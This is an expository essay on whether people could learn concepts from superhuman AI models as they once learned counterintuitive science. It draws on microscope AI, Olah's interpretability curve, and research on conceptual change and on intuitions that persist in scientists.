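# How people came to grasp counterintuitive science, and whether they could learn concepts from AI models in the same way

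## The argument that past science shows people can learn from AI models

Imaginary numbers, non-Euclidean geometry, statistics and quantum mechanics struck capable people as absurd or unthinkable at first. Students now learn them from textbooks, and engineers rely on them daily. People may face a similar task in learning counterintuitive concepts from AI. Computer programs have outplayed the best humans at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since the late 2010s. Such *superhuman systems*, which perform a given task better than any human, may do so partly by using concepts that no human has.

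A *concept* here is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps with sorting cases, making predictions or solving problems. For example, a chess player who has the concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, finds forks in positions she has never seen. A *machine concept* is a concept that a model (a trained AI program) has learned and represents internally, whether or not people have it too.

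Some researchers want people to learn concepts from AI models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists learning from superhuman models among the benefits of studying the insides of AI systems. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) hope that large language models, the models behind chatbots, can teach people what they have learned, so that humans do not "fall increasingly far from understanding them".

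People have learned counterintuitive science before, which is one reason to think they could learn new concepts from AI models. This is the *argument from precedent*. Judging it requires some idea of what people would be learning and what would count as having learned it.

### Microscope AI

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. It stores what it learns in the numbers that fix these operations, called parameters, rather than in sentences. An automatic procedure, not an engineer, sets the parameters. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each one to make the output slightly less wrong across a huge stock of examples. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in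 Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine image networks, the smallest with 6.8 million parameters and the largest with 89 million.

Suppose an image-recognition network with 6.8 million parameters distinguishes beagles from other dogs partly by their long ears. Its parameters make some internal unit, a component that outputs numbers, respond strongly when long ears appear in the picture, but the sentence "beagles have long ears" isn't written anywhere in the network. Someone who read through a printout of all the parameters would learn nothing new about dogs. A chatbot does produce sentences, but they may or may not describe the computation that produced them.

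Interpretability researchers try to read these numbers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought this work could make advanced AI safer. Evan Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

One idea in the post is *microscope AI*, in which people train a model, read out what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, instead of letting the model act. Olah explained the difference with Google Translate. The ordinary service is valuable for the translations it returns. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network, so that a linguist could study it. Both versions could be trained in the same way. In his comments, Olah wrote that Nick Cammarata coined the term,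 and that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

The word "microscope" is also used more loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind describes its published interpretability tools as "a microscope" for looking inside models. Those tools are used to study the model itself, whereas microscope AI uses the model as part of the instrument for studying whatever the model learned about, such as language, proteins or chess.

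Olah agreed with the common view that agents, AI systems that take actions themselves, would probably be more competitive than the proposal. He placed most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before its release. In Hubinger's description, the insights could guide action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". The argument from precedent applies only if people have to learn the knowledge. If software both extracts and applies it, the history of human learning is irrelevant.

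For people to learn a concept from an AI model, someone has to extract it from the network's numbers, and people then have to be able to understand it. Olah was optimistic about extraction. He pictured a kind of reverse compiler that turns a network into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the whole Linux kernel (the core of an operating system, millions of lines), yet faithful to the original. As a working standard for faithfulness, his colleague Gabriel Goh proposed that the readable version should be able to replace the network with no loss of final accuracy. One worry was that such code would consist of arithmetic on continuous quantities. Goh argued from precedent that this is not so alien, since people already understand numerical algorithms, including a well-known one for finding matching points in images.

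In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan argued that a system's concepts may be hard to extract even if they are easy to understand. He noted that humans easily understand human concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. History can help only with the second step, understanding a concept once it has been extracted, because nobody had to extract the imaginary unit from a table of parameters before teaching it.

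### Olah's curve

The second step may be harder or easier depending on how strong the model is. Olah drew a graph of interpretability against model strength, and Hubinger explains it in his post, going from the weakest models to the strongest.

Very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression for house prices has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficient for floor area is the price of an extra square metre, other things being equal. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts the task requires, so they use confused substitutes that do not quite track anything real. With more capacity, he thought, models can express the proper concepts and become interpretable again. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1, from 2014, more interpretable than AlexNet, from 2012. He guessed that interpretability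 keeps rising until about human-level performance, then falls as models move on to concepts that are still crisp "but now quite alien".

A weak model's confused concepts are hard to read because they are poorly defined. An alien concept is well defined, but readers have no concept of their own to match it to. Hubinger made a similar point when he attributed the curve's final fall to having an unaided human do the reading. He thought the curve might keep rising or level off if the human had help from AI.

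A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the graph. Olah, who called his answer wild speculation, thought the program must have abstractions that human Go players neither have nor anticipate. He thought the same was true of ordinary image classifiers, from which he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand the program's abstractions. He imagined the graph's downward slope as abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them "but take more and more effort to understand".

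On this view, learning concepts from AI models may get harder but never becomes impossible. The question is how quickly the difficulty grows and what people can do to reduce it. The history of quantum mechanics and other counterintuitive science is the best available record of people working through this kind of difficulty.

The well-known curve rests on limited evidence. In a discussion under the later post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah recalled drawing it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition", and asked people not to take it too seriously. It was based on a handful of unsystematic observations of image models. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand with no intermediate layer of units and very hard to understand with one, and larger models after that seemed to get gradually clearer. Olah listed several other possible explanations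 for the pattern, for instance that weaker models had memorised quirks of easier datasets, or that they packed several unrelated features into the same units. The same post includes an objection from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who doubted that the dip exists for language models at all, because the tiniest ones were easier to interpret than the large ones.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested part of the curve. More than 1,900 online participants looked at pictures that activate a given unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine networks and 767 units, participants got about 80% right when the examples were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing, but scores dropped sharply when the task was made harder. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the model Olah had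 praised for its clarity. The newest designs did slightly worse. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and weaker convolutional networks, an older family of image models, tended to be less interpretable, which is closer to Olah's picture. But vision transformers, a newer family, also tended to score low. So there is some evidence that interpretability rose up to the models of 2014, but little sign that it kept rising. However, Zimmermann and colleagues tested units one at a time, so their method would miss a concept spread over many units.

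There is only indirect evidence about the most capable models, whose concepts are supposed to become alien to people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared image classifiers with recordings from the part of the primate brain that handles object recognition. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it, and the most accurate ones had become poor predictors of the brain's responses. One of the superhuman networks, released in 2023, predicted those responses no better than a small network from 2019. This fits the idea that models drift away from human ways of seeing as they surpass human performance. It does not settle whether people could learn the concepts the models use, since people learned the square root of minus one even though nothing in primate vision resembles it.

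### Three grades of grasp

Much of the disagreement about whether people "really understand" quantum mechanics comes from using "learned" for different achievements. Learning can be divided into three grades, and compound interest is an example of a concept that people learn at all three.

Suppose someone puts $1,000 into an account that pays 7% a year and leaves it for 30 years. The balance is the deposit multiplied by 1.07 once for every year:

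1,000 × 1.07³⁰ ≈ $7,612

*Working use* of a concept means getting correct answers by following its rules. A bank clerk who calculates interest by typing the deposit, the rate and the number of years into a formula has working use of the concept, even if he doesn't know why the formula works.

*Understanding* is being able to explain the concept, apply it to new cases and predict results without a full calculation. A person at this grade can explain that the balance is more than the $3,100 that thirty yearly interest payments of $70 would produce, because each year's interest earns interest in later years. She recognises the same process in an unpaid credit card bill or a growing colony of bacteria. She can also reason that money at 7% doubles roughly every ten years, so thirty years means three doublings, or about eight times the deposit, and the next ten years would add about as much as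 the balance at year thirty.

*Intuition* is fast, effortless and correct judgement. Somebody who has worked with investments for years hears that $1,000 will earn seven per cent a year for thirty years and at once senses a sum several times the deposit. An answer of $3,100 looks wrong to him before he has worked anything out. Many people have a quick feeling about compound interest, but it isn't intuition in this sense, because it gives them the straight-line answer, which is wrong.

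A person can stop at any of these grades, and an examination that requires only the balance will not show which one. Working use would not satisfy Kim and colleagues. They argue that a person's own mental model of what a machine does matters beyond success at the task, because it keeps people from falling behind as the machines improve.

### The four premises

With the grades in hand, the argument from precedent comes down to four premises.

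1. The historical concepts lay outside the intuition of those who first met them.
2. People came to grasp them.
3. The means by which they did so, notation, tools and training, would work for other concepts.
4. Machine concepts resemble the historical ones in the respects that matter.

The conclusion that people can come to grasp machine concepts follows with some probability at best, because this is an argument from analogy. The premises also need different kinds of support. Historians and psychologists would have to settle whether non-Euclidean geometry really lay outside everyone's intuition or was merely unfamiliar, and without premise 1 the old cases would be no guide to alien concepts. Premise 3 generalises from a few successes to concepts that nobody has seen yet. Premise 4 makes a comparison, but most of what is on one side of it has yet to be extracted from models' parameters.

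In the second premise, "grasp" can mean either being able to use a concept or understanding it. If people only learned to use a historical concept, then the precedent supports only the claim that people could learn to use a concept from an AI model. Physicists' ability to calculate correctly does not by itself show that people could understand superhuman systems.

People learning from AI models may also have help that earlier learners never had, which would support the third premise. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chess model that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player almost knows, which psychologists after Lev Vygotsky call the zone of proximal development, and then use tailored puzzles to teach her a superhuman concept with the made-up name super_chess_37. If such a tutor worked, people might learn machine concepts faster than the history suggests,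 but the reason would be the tutor, not the historical precedent.

How well people need to grasp a concept depends on what they want to use it for. If a hospital extracts from a model a formula that predicts kidney failure from a few blood values, doctors can apply it with working use alone, as the clerk applies his. Deciding whether the formula still holds for children, or for patients on a new drug, takes understanding, and so does building further science on it. An auditor who reads a model's concepts to find out whether it has learned a dangerous proxy for what its makers wanted also needs understanding, because she has to foresee what the model will do in untried cases. Intuition becomes necessary when there is no time to reason. Grandmasters have studied chess concepts that researchers drew from the program AlphaZero, an experiment that *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites as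 a sign of what is possible. A player with two minutes left on the clock can use such a concept only if she sees it at a glance. A person who must step in while a fast system is running needs intuition for the same reason.

If people mostly learned only to use counterintuitive science, that history would be encouraging for the hospital but would give the auditor very little evidence to rely on.

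## How a learner moves from an everyday theory to a scientific one

People usually come to a scientific concept with an *intuitive theory*, an everyday account of motion, matter or living things that they formed before any teaching. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that this theory, rather than a lack of facts, is the main barrier to learning science. If she is right, learning a counterintuitive concept takes more than a clear explanation, and a student may well learn to use the concept without fully understanding it.

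### Adding facts and changing concepts

Some learning adds new beliefs but leaves the learner's concepts the same. Psychologists call this enrichment. For example, a child who knows what mammals are and hears that aardvarks are mammals can infer that aardvarks bear live young. *Conceptual change* alters the concepts themselves, so that the learner can think something she could not think before.

Weight and density are a well-studied case. Adults explain an object's weight by its size and the density of its material. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, argue that children of about five to seven have a single concept covering both weight and density. One concept can cover both because "heavy" always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy compared with other telephones, and a steel ball can be heavy for its size. A child may use either standard, depending on the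 situation, without noticing that "heavy for its size" describes a separate property, the density of the material.

Adult scientists have also treated two concepts as one. The members of the Florentine Academy, who made the first systematic use of the thermometer in the 17th century, had a single concept for both the heat that makes water boil and the hotness a hand feels. In the 18th century, Joseph Black separated them. He explained the melting of snow by the amount of heat it takes and the freezing of water by its temperature, and he stated laws connecting heat and temperature.

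Smith and colleagues tested 78 children between the ages of three and nine. They first checked whether children treat size and weight as one concept, as some of Jean Piaget's experiments had suggested. Some of his subjects thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. The children in the new study handled cubes such as a small steel one weighing 440 grams and a large polystyrene one weighing 42 grams. They predicted which cubes would fit into a box, and which would collapse a foam bridge and squash the toy alligator under it. If size and weight were one concept, small heavy cubes and large light ones should have caused the most errors. But the children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They made more about the bridge, where the error rate was lower for the small heavy and large light cubes (10%) than for the others (14%).

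Children separated weight from density later. The youngest thought of weight mainly as how heavy a thing feels, and had no concept of density. Five- to seven-year-olds mixed "heavy" with "heavy for its size". By eight or nine, children used the two as distinct concepts and regarded weight as a basic property of matter. If a teacher tells a six-year-old that steel is denser than wood, the child will probably take "denser" to mean "heavier", and any log that outweighs a nail will seem to prove the teacher wrong.

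Some researchers doubt that children's errors reveal a missing concept. Kloos (2010) argues that every answer depends on the child's knowledge and the task together, so no experiment can isolate a gap in the child's knowledge. Kloos and Somerville (2001) cite an experiment in which preschoolers linked an object's density to whether it would float or sink. This result is a problem for Smith and colleagues, because by their criterion a child with no concept of density should never apply even part of it. It may still be true, more narrowly, that preschoolers can track density in floating objects but can't yet reuse it to compare materials.

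### Rival accounts of what changes

*Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) borrowed a model of conceptual change from the philosophy of science. In this model, learners, like scientists, give up a central idea only if they are dissatisfied with it and find the new one intelligible, plausible from the start and fruitful, meaning that it opens up further questions.

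Posner and colleagues illustrated the conditions with interviews about Einstein's special theory of relativity, in which moving clocks run slow and moving rods contract. The students had just completed a unit on it in an introductory college course. One student and a tutor on the course both fitted Einstein's results into Newton's picture of the world. The student could not give up the idea of a single universal time ("Time only goes at one rate, right?"). She reconciled the theory with this idea by comparing time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one chooses to put zero. The tutor decided that moving rods only look shorter and that someone travelling with the rod knows its real length.

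A third student readily accepted that lengths change. He knew that certain short-lived particles last longer in experiments than Newtonian mechanics allows, and that relativity correctly predicts how long they last. But he had also wrongly concluded that two cameras passing each other and photographing the same clocks at the same instant would show different times. He had learned to expect strange conclusions, so he did not notice that this one was a mistake. People learning concepts from a superhuman AI system could easily make the same error.

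The interviews suggest that dissatisfaction is hard to produce. An experiment that contradicts a student's theory will trouble her only if she understands why the result conflicts with it, thinks the two must be reconciled, cares about consistency and has failed to explain the result away. Posner and colleagues expected change to be gradual, with false starts and reversals. They also warned that students can apply the formulas of relativity without revising their ideas of space and time, and so without understanding the theory.

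For Carey, the hardest of these conditions is intelligibility. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, she holds that an old and a new theory can be *incommensurable*, meaning that the beliefs of one cannot be expressed in the concepts of the other. Kuhn's classic example is burning. Chemists once explained it as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and nothing in the later oxygen theory corresponds to phlogiston. In Carey's view, preschoolers who insist that cars are alive likewise have a different concept of life from adults, so they aren't simply wrong about cars. They also lump dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent things together as "not alive."

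Concepts can change in several ways. One concept may split into two, as when a learner separates weight from density. Two may merge, as when Galileo replaced Aristotle's natural and violent motion with a single concept of motion. A simple property may turn out to be a relation, as when Newton made weight a relation between two objects. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, add that after a true split the old merged concept has no role in the new theory. The old intuition may well survive in the person, though, since Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, found traces of such intuitions even in professional scientists. Incommensurability can also be partial. Smith and colleagues point out that successive theories share some data and some parts of their concepts, so a learner can start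 from what they have in common.

Michelene Chi, a cognitive psychologist, argues that the difficulty comes from the basic category to which a learner assigns a concept. Many students think of heat as a substance that flows into objects and can get trapped there, while physicists treat it as a process involving the motion of particles. A student who corrects a belief about heat but still thinks of it as a substance will keep drawing the wrong inferences. On Chi's account, the student has to move the concept to another category, and may first have to learn that the category exists.

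In Stella Vosniadou's framework theory, which is closer to Carey's, children start school with a fairly coherent framework based on everyday experience and revise it slowly (summarised in Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou, 2025, *Changing Pre-Service Teachers’ Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*). Misconceptions often arise when a child fits a scientific statement into the old framework. For example, some children hear that the Earth is round but feel sure that the ground is flat, so they picture a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside.

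Andrea diSessa doubts that learners have an everyday theory to replace. In his view, everyday physics consists of many small, loosely connected intuitions, such as "closer means stronger". That intuition works for a campfire but fails when someone uses it to explain summer by saying that the Earth is nearer the sun. Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019), in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, call diSessa's view knowledge-in-pieces and the opposing view knowledge-as-theory. If diSessa is right, students have to learn where each intuition applies and build their intuitions into something more systematic, rather than reject them.

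Someone with a wrong theory should make the same kind of error across many problems, whereas someone with fragments should be erratic, because small changes in a problem will trigger different intuitions. Research on falling objects favours diSessa's account. *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* (Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research and describes students who hesitate and shift their reasoning with the context. Even the belief that heavier things fall faster is sometimes right. If two balls of the same size fall from a roof, air slows the lighter one more, so the heavier one lands first. However, young children's ideas about matter seem more systematic, so one account may not fit every subject.

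### Fodor's argument against learning new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that conceptual change of Carey's kind was impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it against examples.
2. A learner can form only those hypotheses that her existing concepts can express.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the very concept that she is trying to learn.

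A learner who acquires a concept by testing a hypothesis about it must already be able to express that concept. Suppose a teacher sorts cards and calls some of them "daxes". A pupil guesses that a dax is a red square, checks a few more cards and finds that she is right. She has learned a new word, but she could already think about red squares. A pupil who has separate concepts of weight and volume can learn density in the same way, because she only needs to divide weight by volume. But a pupil whose concept of weight is still mixed up with density can't state the hypothesis, so she can't test it.

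Fodor concluded that the basic concepts from which people build all others must be innate, which would require a great many innate concepts. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, agrees that nobody can define "cause", "seven" or "gold" in terms of colours, shapes and other perceptual features. But she denies that innate concepts determine everything a person can ever think.

If Fodor was right, the people who learned quantum mechanics only combined concepts they already had, and their success is no precedent for learning a machine concept that no such combination can express.

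### How children learn to count

Carey replies that some learning, which she calls *bootstrapping*, does not start from a hypothesis that the learner can already state. The learner first picks up a set of symbols and the relations among them, with little idea of what the symbols mean. The symbols serve as placeholders until the learner gives them meaning by connecting them to things he or she does understand. *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2004) details her main example, how children learn the counting numbers.

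Infants start with two ways of representing number. One gives a rough sense of quantity, much as people sense loudness. Seven-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12, because telling quantities apart depends on their ratio. The other tracks individual objects exactly, but only up to three. Infants who see three things go into a box reach in until they have taken out all three, but if they see four go in, they may take out one and stop looking. Neither system can represent exactly fifteen, or the fact that every number is one more than the number before it.

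At about two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five", but to them the list is a rhyme like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". They can even touch objects one by one as they recite, without knowing what the words are for. A child who understands only "one" will hand over one penny when asked for one. When asked for two or five, she grabs a handful, which is no bigger for five than for two. Six to nine months later she learns "two", and some months after that "three". Carey thinks children learn these words the way they learn "a" and the plural, with help from the mental system that tracks up to three objects.

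Differences between languages support the idea that grammar helps children learn what number words mean. Chinese and Japanese do not mark singular and plural, and children who speak them learn the meaning of "one" several months later than English speakers, though they learn to recite the number words just as early. Russian uses one plural form after two, three and four and another after five to ten. Russian children who understand only "one" or "two" already hand over fewer objects when asked for "three" than when asked for "six".

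The child now has two kinds of order. In the list, "two" comes after "one" and "three" after "two". Among the sets she can track, each is one object larger than the last. Carey suggests that the child notices this parallel, which Carey calls "a wild analogy", and infers a general rule that if a number word refers to a set of *n* things, the next word refers to a set of *n* + 1. "Five" then has an exact meaning for the child, which neither of the infant systems could represent.

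Children's behaviour changes at about this time. If a child who understands counting tries to give someone four objects and counts five, she takes one away. Children who know only the first few number words almost always add more. Children take about a year and a half to get from reciting the list of number words to understanding it.

Carey thinks people learn physics in a similar way. In her account, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, students first learn force, mass and acceleration through their relations to one another, without being able to define any of them in concepts they already have. A student who can write *F* = *ma* and solve for *a* has a placeholder structure, and may understand it only later. If so, using concepts before understanding them is often a normal step towards understanding them.

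A follower of Fodor can reply that the crucial step assumes what it is meant to explain, because the child must already grasp "next" and "one more" to generalise from the first three number words. On this view, "five" is just a combination of concepts she already had. Carey can answer that the child had these ideas only for sets of up to three, and could not extend them without the list of number words. They would then disagree about whether a learner could "already express" a thought that she could not have put together without an external set of symbols.

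The first three number words also fit more than one rule. They fit the ordinary numbers and, equally well, a system that starts again after twelve, like the hours on a clock. Something else must lead children to the right generalisation, and it is missing from Carey's account.

Other philosophers accept that people can learn new basic concepts but question Carey's explanation. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, argue that people also learn such concepts without bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping is more than one process. Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, thinks Carey escapes Fodor's paradox by giving up a hidden assumption about how psychology must explain learning. In Shea's view, the meanings of the old concepts do not by themselves explain how someone learns the new one.

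If Carey is broadly right, people can learn concepts they couldn't express before, but they need external symbols with the right relations among them, such as the count list ("one, two, three") that adults teach children. A superhuman Go program provides only moves and evaluations, so somebody would have to devise the symbols before anyone could learn its concepts this way.

### How well teaching works

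Mechanics is the best place to see how often ordinary teaching gets students past formulas, because physicists have a standard test for it. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion, in everyday language and with almost no calculation. Its wrong answers are tempting because they match common intuitions. Teachers usually give it at the start and end of a course and work out the *normalised gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

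g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the average percentage scores before and after. A class that rises from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so its gain is 0.25.

In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake published a comparison of 62 introductory courses with more than 6,000 students. In the 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, set laboratory exercises and calculation problems, the average gain was 0.23, and every course was below 0.3. In the 48 "interactive engagement" courses, where students worked on conceptual questions and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers, the average gain was 0.48, still less than half of the possible improvement. According to Potvin and colleagues, Hake concluded that traditional courses give the average student little basic understanding of Newtonian mechanics.

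Hake did not assign students to courses at random, and teachers who try new methods may be better or keener anyway. But Joshua Von Korff and colleagues (2016), in *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics*, pooled published results for about 50,000 students and again found larger gains in interactive courses. Jayson Nissen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains on concept inventories*, found that normalized gain, the measure Hake used, favours classes that start with high scores, so comparisons between very different groups of students can mislead.

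Students can also answer a conceptual question correctly by repeating a memorised slogan. Physics students learn that all objects fall at the same rate, which is true in a vacuum, but many apply it to objects falling through air. Potvin and colleagues found the same mistake in published research. A 1983 diagnostic test asked which of two balls of equal size, weighing 5 and 50 pounds, would reach the ground first from a roof. Its author marked "at the same time" as correct, although in air the heavier ball lands first. Other students give the approved answer and later admit that they never believed it.

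Researchers have also tried to produce conceptual change with *refutation texts*, which state a misconception, say that it is false and then explain the correct view. Most studies have found these texts more effective than ordinary textbook prose. But in a preregistered experiment by Yazbec and colleagues, 157 college students read both kinds of text on topics from Newton's laws to inflation, and the kind of text had no direct effect on how much they improved. Skopeliti and colleagues got the best results by combining refutation with an analogy, but their 160 trainee teachers were revising beliefs about teaching and learning, which may be easier to change than beliefs about matter or motion.

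Carey describes two ways of teaching older children to separate weight from density. In the first, the teacher asks them to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, then of half a grain, and so on. Most children agree that at some point the piece weighs nothing. The teacher then asks how a pile that weighs two grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing. In the second, children study a drawing of boxes with dots in them. They learn to tell the total number of dots from the number per box, and then treat weight as the total and density as the amount per unit of volume. Carey cites a 1997 comparison in which a curriculum that used visual models like these worked better than a closely matched one without them.

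## Whether training removes old intuitions

A student who has learned to separate weight from density no longer takes "denser" to mean "heavier". On the *replacement* view, her old concept has turned into the new one and none of it remains. On the *coexistence* view, she still has the old concept but has learned when to ignore it, and the two compete whenever they lead to different answers.

Carey, Chi and Vosniadou disagree about what changes when people learn science. In *Bundles of Contradiction*, the psychologists Shtulman and Lombrozo argue that all three still assume that scientific theories replace intuitive ones in some way. Shtulman and Lombrozo think the two kinds of theory coexist, and that people keep the intuitive ones because they stay useful. For example, a gardener deciding where to plant a hedge can treat the sun as moving across the sky, even though she knows the Earth is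 turning.

If training replaces old intuitions, someone who studies a concept from an AI model for long enough should be able to trust her first impulse about it, but if the old intuitions persist alongside the new concept, that impulse may stay wrong however long she studies.

### Timed true-or-false questions

Most adults know that the moon orbits the Earth and that the Earth orbits the sun. The two statements are equally short and simple, but the second contradicts what a child sees in the sky. If learning astronomy erased the child's theory that the sun circles the Earth, adults should confirm both statements equally fast. If the theory survives, adults should take longer to confirm the second, because they have to settle a conflict before they answer.

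Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, first tried this with 65 undergraduates. Each student judged 200 statements from ten subjects. In half of the statements the intuitive and the scientific theory agree, and in the other half they conflict. For example, "ovens produce heat" is true on both theories and "rain produces heat" is false on both. "Coats produce heat" is true only on the intuitive theory, and "pressure produces heat" only on the scientific one. Some of the results were:

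| Subject | Correct, theories agree | Correct, theories conflict | Time, theories agree | Time, theories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.5 s | 4.1 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 3.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.8 s | 4.0 s |

Guessing would give 50%, so many of these students had probably never learned the scientific theories of motion and evolution. Their errors on those two subjects are evidence of failed teaching and don't show that an old theory survives beside a new one. Response times for correct answers are better evidence of whether it does. When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, they still found a statistically significant delay in nine of the ten subjects, all except inheritance.

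They published a larger version in 2012, with 150 undergraduates and again 200 statements. Bonar reports in *Science fact or fiction* that the students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, give effect sizes of 0.91 for accuracy and 0.74 for speed. These figures appear to be partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation explained by the kind of statement, after setting aside other influences, such as some students being faster than others. The value can be high even if the delay is short, as long as nearly every student shows it.

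Other evidence doesn't depend on speed. Shtulman and Legare describe people with Alzheimer's disease who define life by movement, seldom name plants as living things and judge the sun, wind and fire to be alive, much as a four-year-old does. If later learning had erased this childhood theory, a disease that takes away that learning should not bring the theory back. However, these patients may be working out an answer afresh from the most obvious cue, as children do.

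### Scientists under time pressure

In 2009 Goldberg and Thompson-Schill found that even biology professors at Yale, who have far more training than undergraduates, were slower and less accurate at recognizing that plants are alive than that animals are.

*An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 physicists, most of them university professors. In a brain scanner, they had up to ten seconds to judge each of 128 short statements, half about physics and half about biology. The statements were paired so that naive and scientific ideas conflicted on one and agreed on the other. The researchers matched the two sets for length and readability, and an average twelve-year-old could have read all the statements.

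On the physics statements, the physicists were right 96.3% of the time where the ideas agree and 80.6% where they conflict. They took about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds on average. So people with doctorates in physics got about one in five of the conflicting physics statements wrong, with time to spare. In biology, their accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.4%, and conflict slowed them less than half as much as in physics. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues warn against reading much into that difference, because they had not matched the physics statements with the biology ones. They also tested no one without a physics degree, so we can't tell from their results how much of the original conflict training had removed.

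Scientists in a hurry also accept explanations that give nature a purpose. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked professional physical scientists to judge such explanations. Shtulman and Young (2024) report in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that physicists were inclined to accept that "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion" and that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. Haste alone doesn't explain these errors, since adults under time pressure are better at rejecting other kinds of false explanation, such as that zebras have black stripes because they eat coal. But the ozone layer does block ultraviolet light, and a hurried physicist may have agreed with that fact and overlooked the claim about purpose.

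Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict directly. In their first experiment, 100 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter and looked at pictures between statements. Textbook-style pictures, such as force diagrams, made the students slightly more accurate but no faster than photographs of dumb-bells and scales did.

In the second experiment, 138 undergraduates took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Their accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81% to 92% in the subject they had studied. They also answered faster, but they sped up just as much in the subject they had not studied, so the researchers attributed this to practice with the task.

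Seven minutes of training is a weak test of whether an intuition can change, just as one short lesson is too little for a beginner to learn to see chess combinations at a glance. Practice also reduced the extra time that students needed for conflicting statements from 138 to 101 milliseconds within a single session. That is a drop of about a quarter, though Shtulman and Young call it minuscule.

### Other explanations for the delay

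People may be slow to confirm that oaks are alive only because they rarely see the words "oak" and "alive" together. Shtulman and Legare tested this with 134 undergraduates. For each statement, they counted how often its subject and predicate appear together in documents in a large research database. The word "alive" appeared in 1.4% of the documents that mention crocodiles and in 0.5% of those that mention oaks. They also had students rate how well each thing fits the intuitive theory, for instance whether it moves on its own and has goals.

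The ratings explained 35% of the differences in accuracy between statements and 26% of the differences in speed. The word counts explained 10% and 5%. Wording matters, but apparently less than the intuitive theory. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because they came from the same students as the answers, whereas the word counts came from a database of publications, which is a crude guide to the language those students hear.

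The ratings may also reflect how typical each example is, which is a simpler explanation than a theory. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, and no one concludes from this that they once had a theory in which penguins weren't birds. Similarly, an oak may just be a less typical living thing than an owl.

People may instead pause over "air has weight" because "weight" has two senses. In everyday use it means how heavy a thing feels, and in that sense air has none. Someone who is deciding which sense is meant has two concepts but no false belief. Shtulman and Legare reply that the delay also appears in scientists and in people who have just learned to put science first. This isn't a strong reply, since both groups still know the everyday sense.

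Results from tasks that use no sentences are harder to explain away. Adults readily judge that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size, but they take longer if the wooden ball is large and the lead one small. According to Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, even expert physicists misremember where a moving object was when it vanished. They typically place it too far along, on a path that fits the old idea of impetus, an internal force that keeps an object moving until the force runs out. Unfamiliar wording or a word's second meaning can't produce that error.

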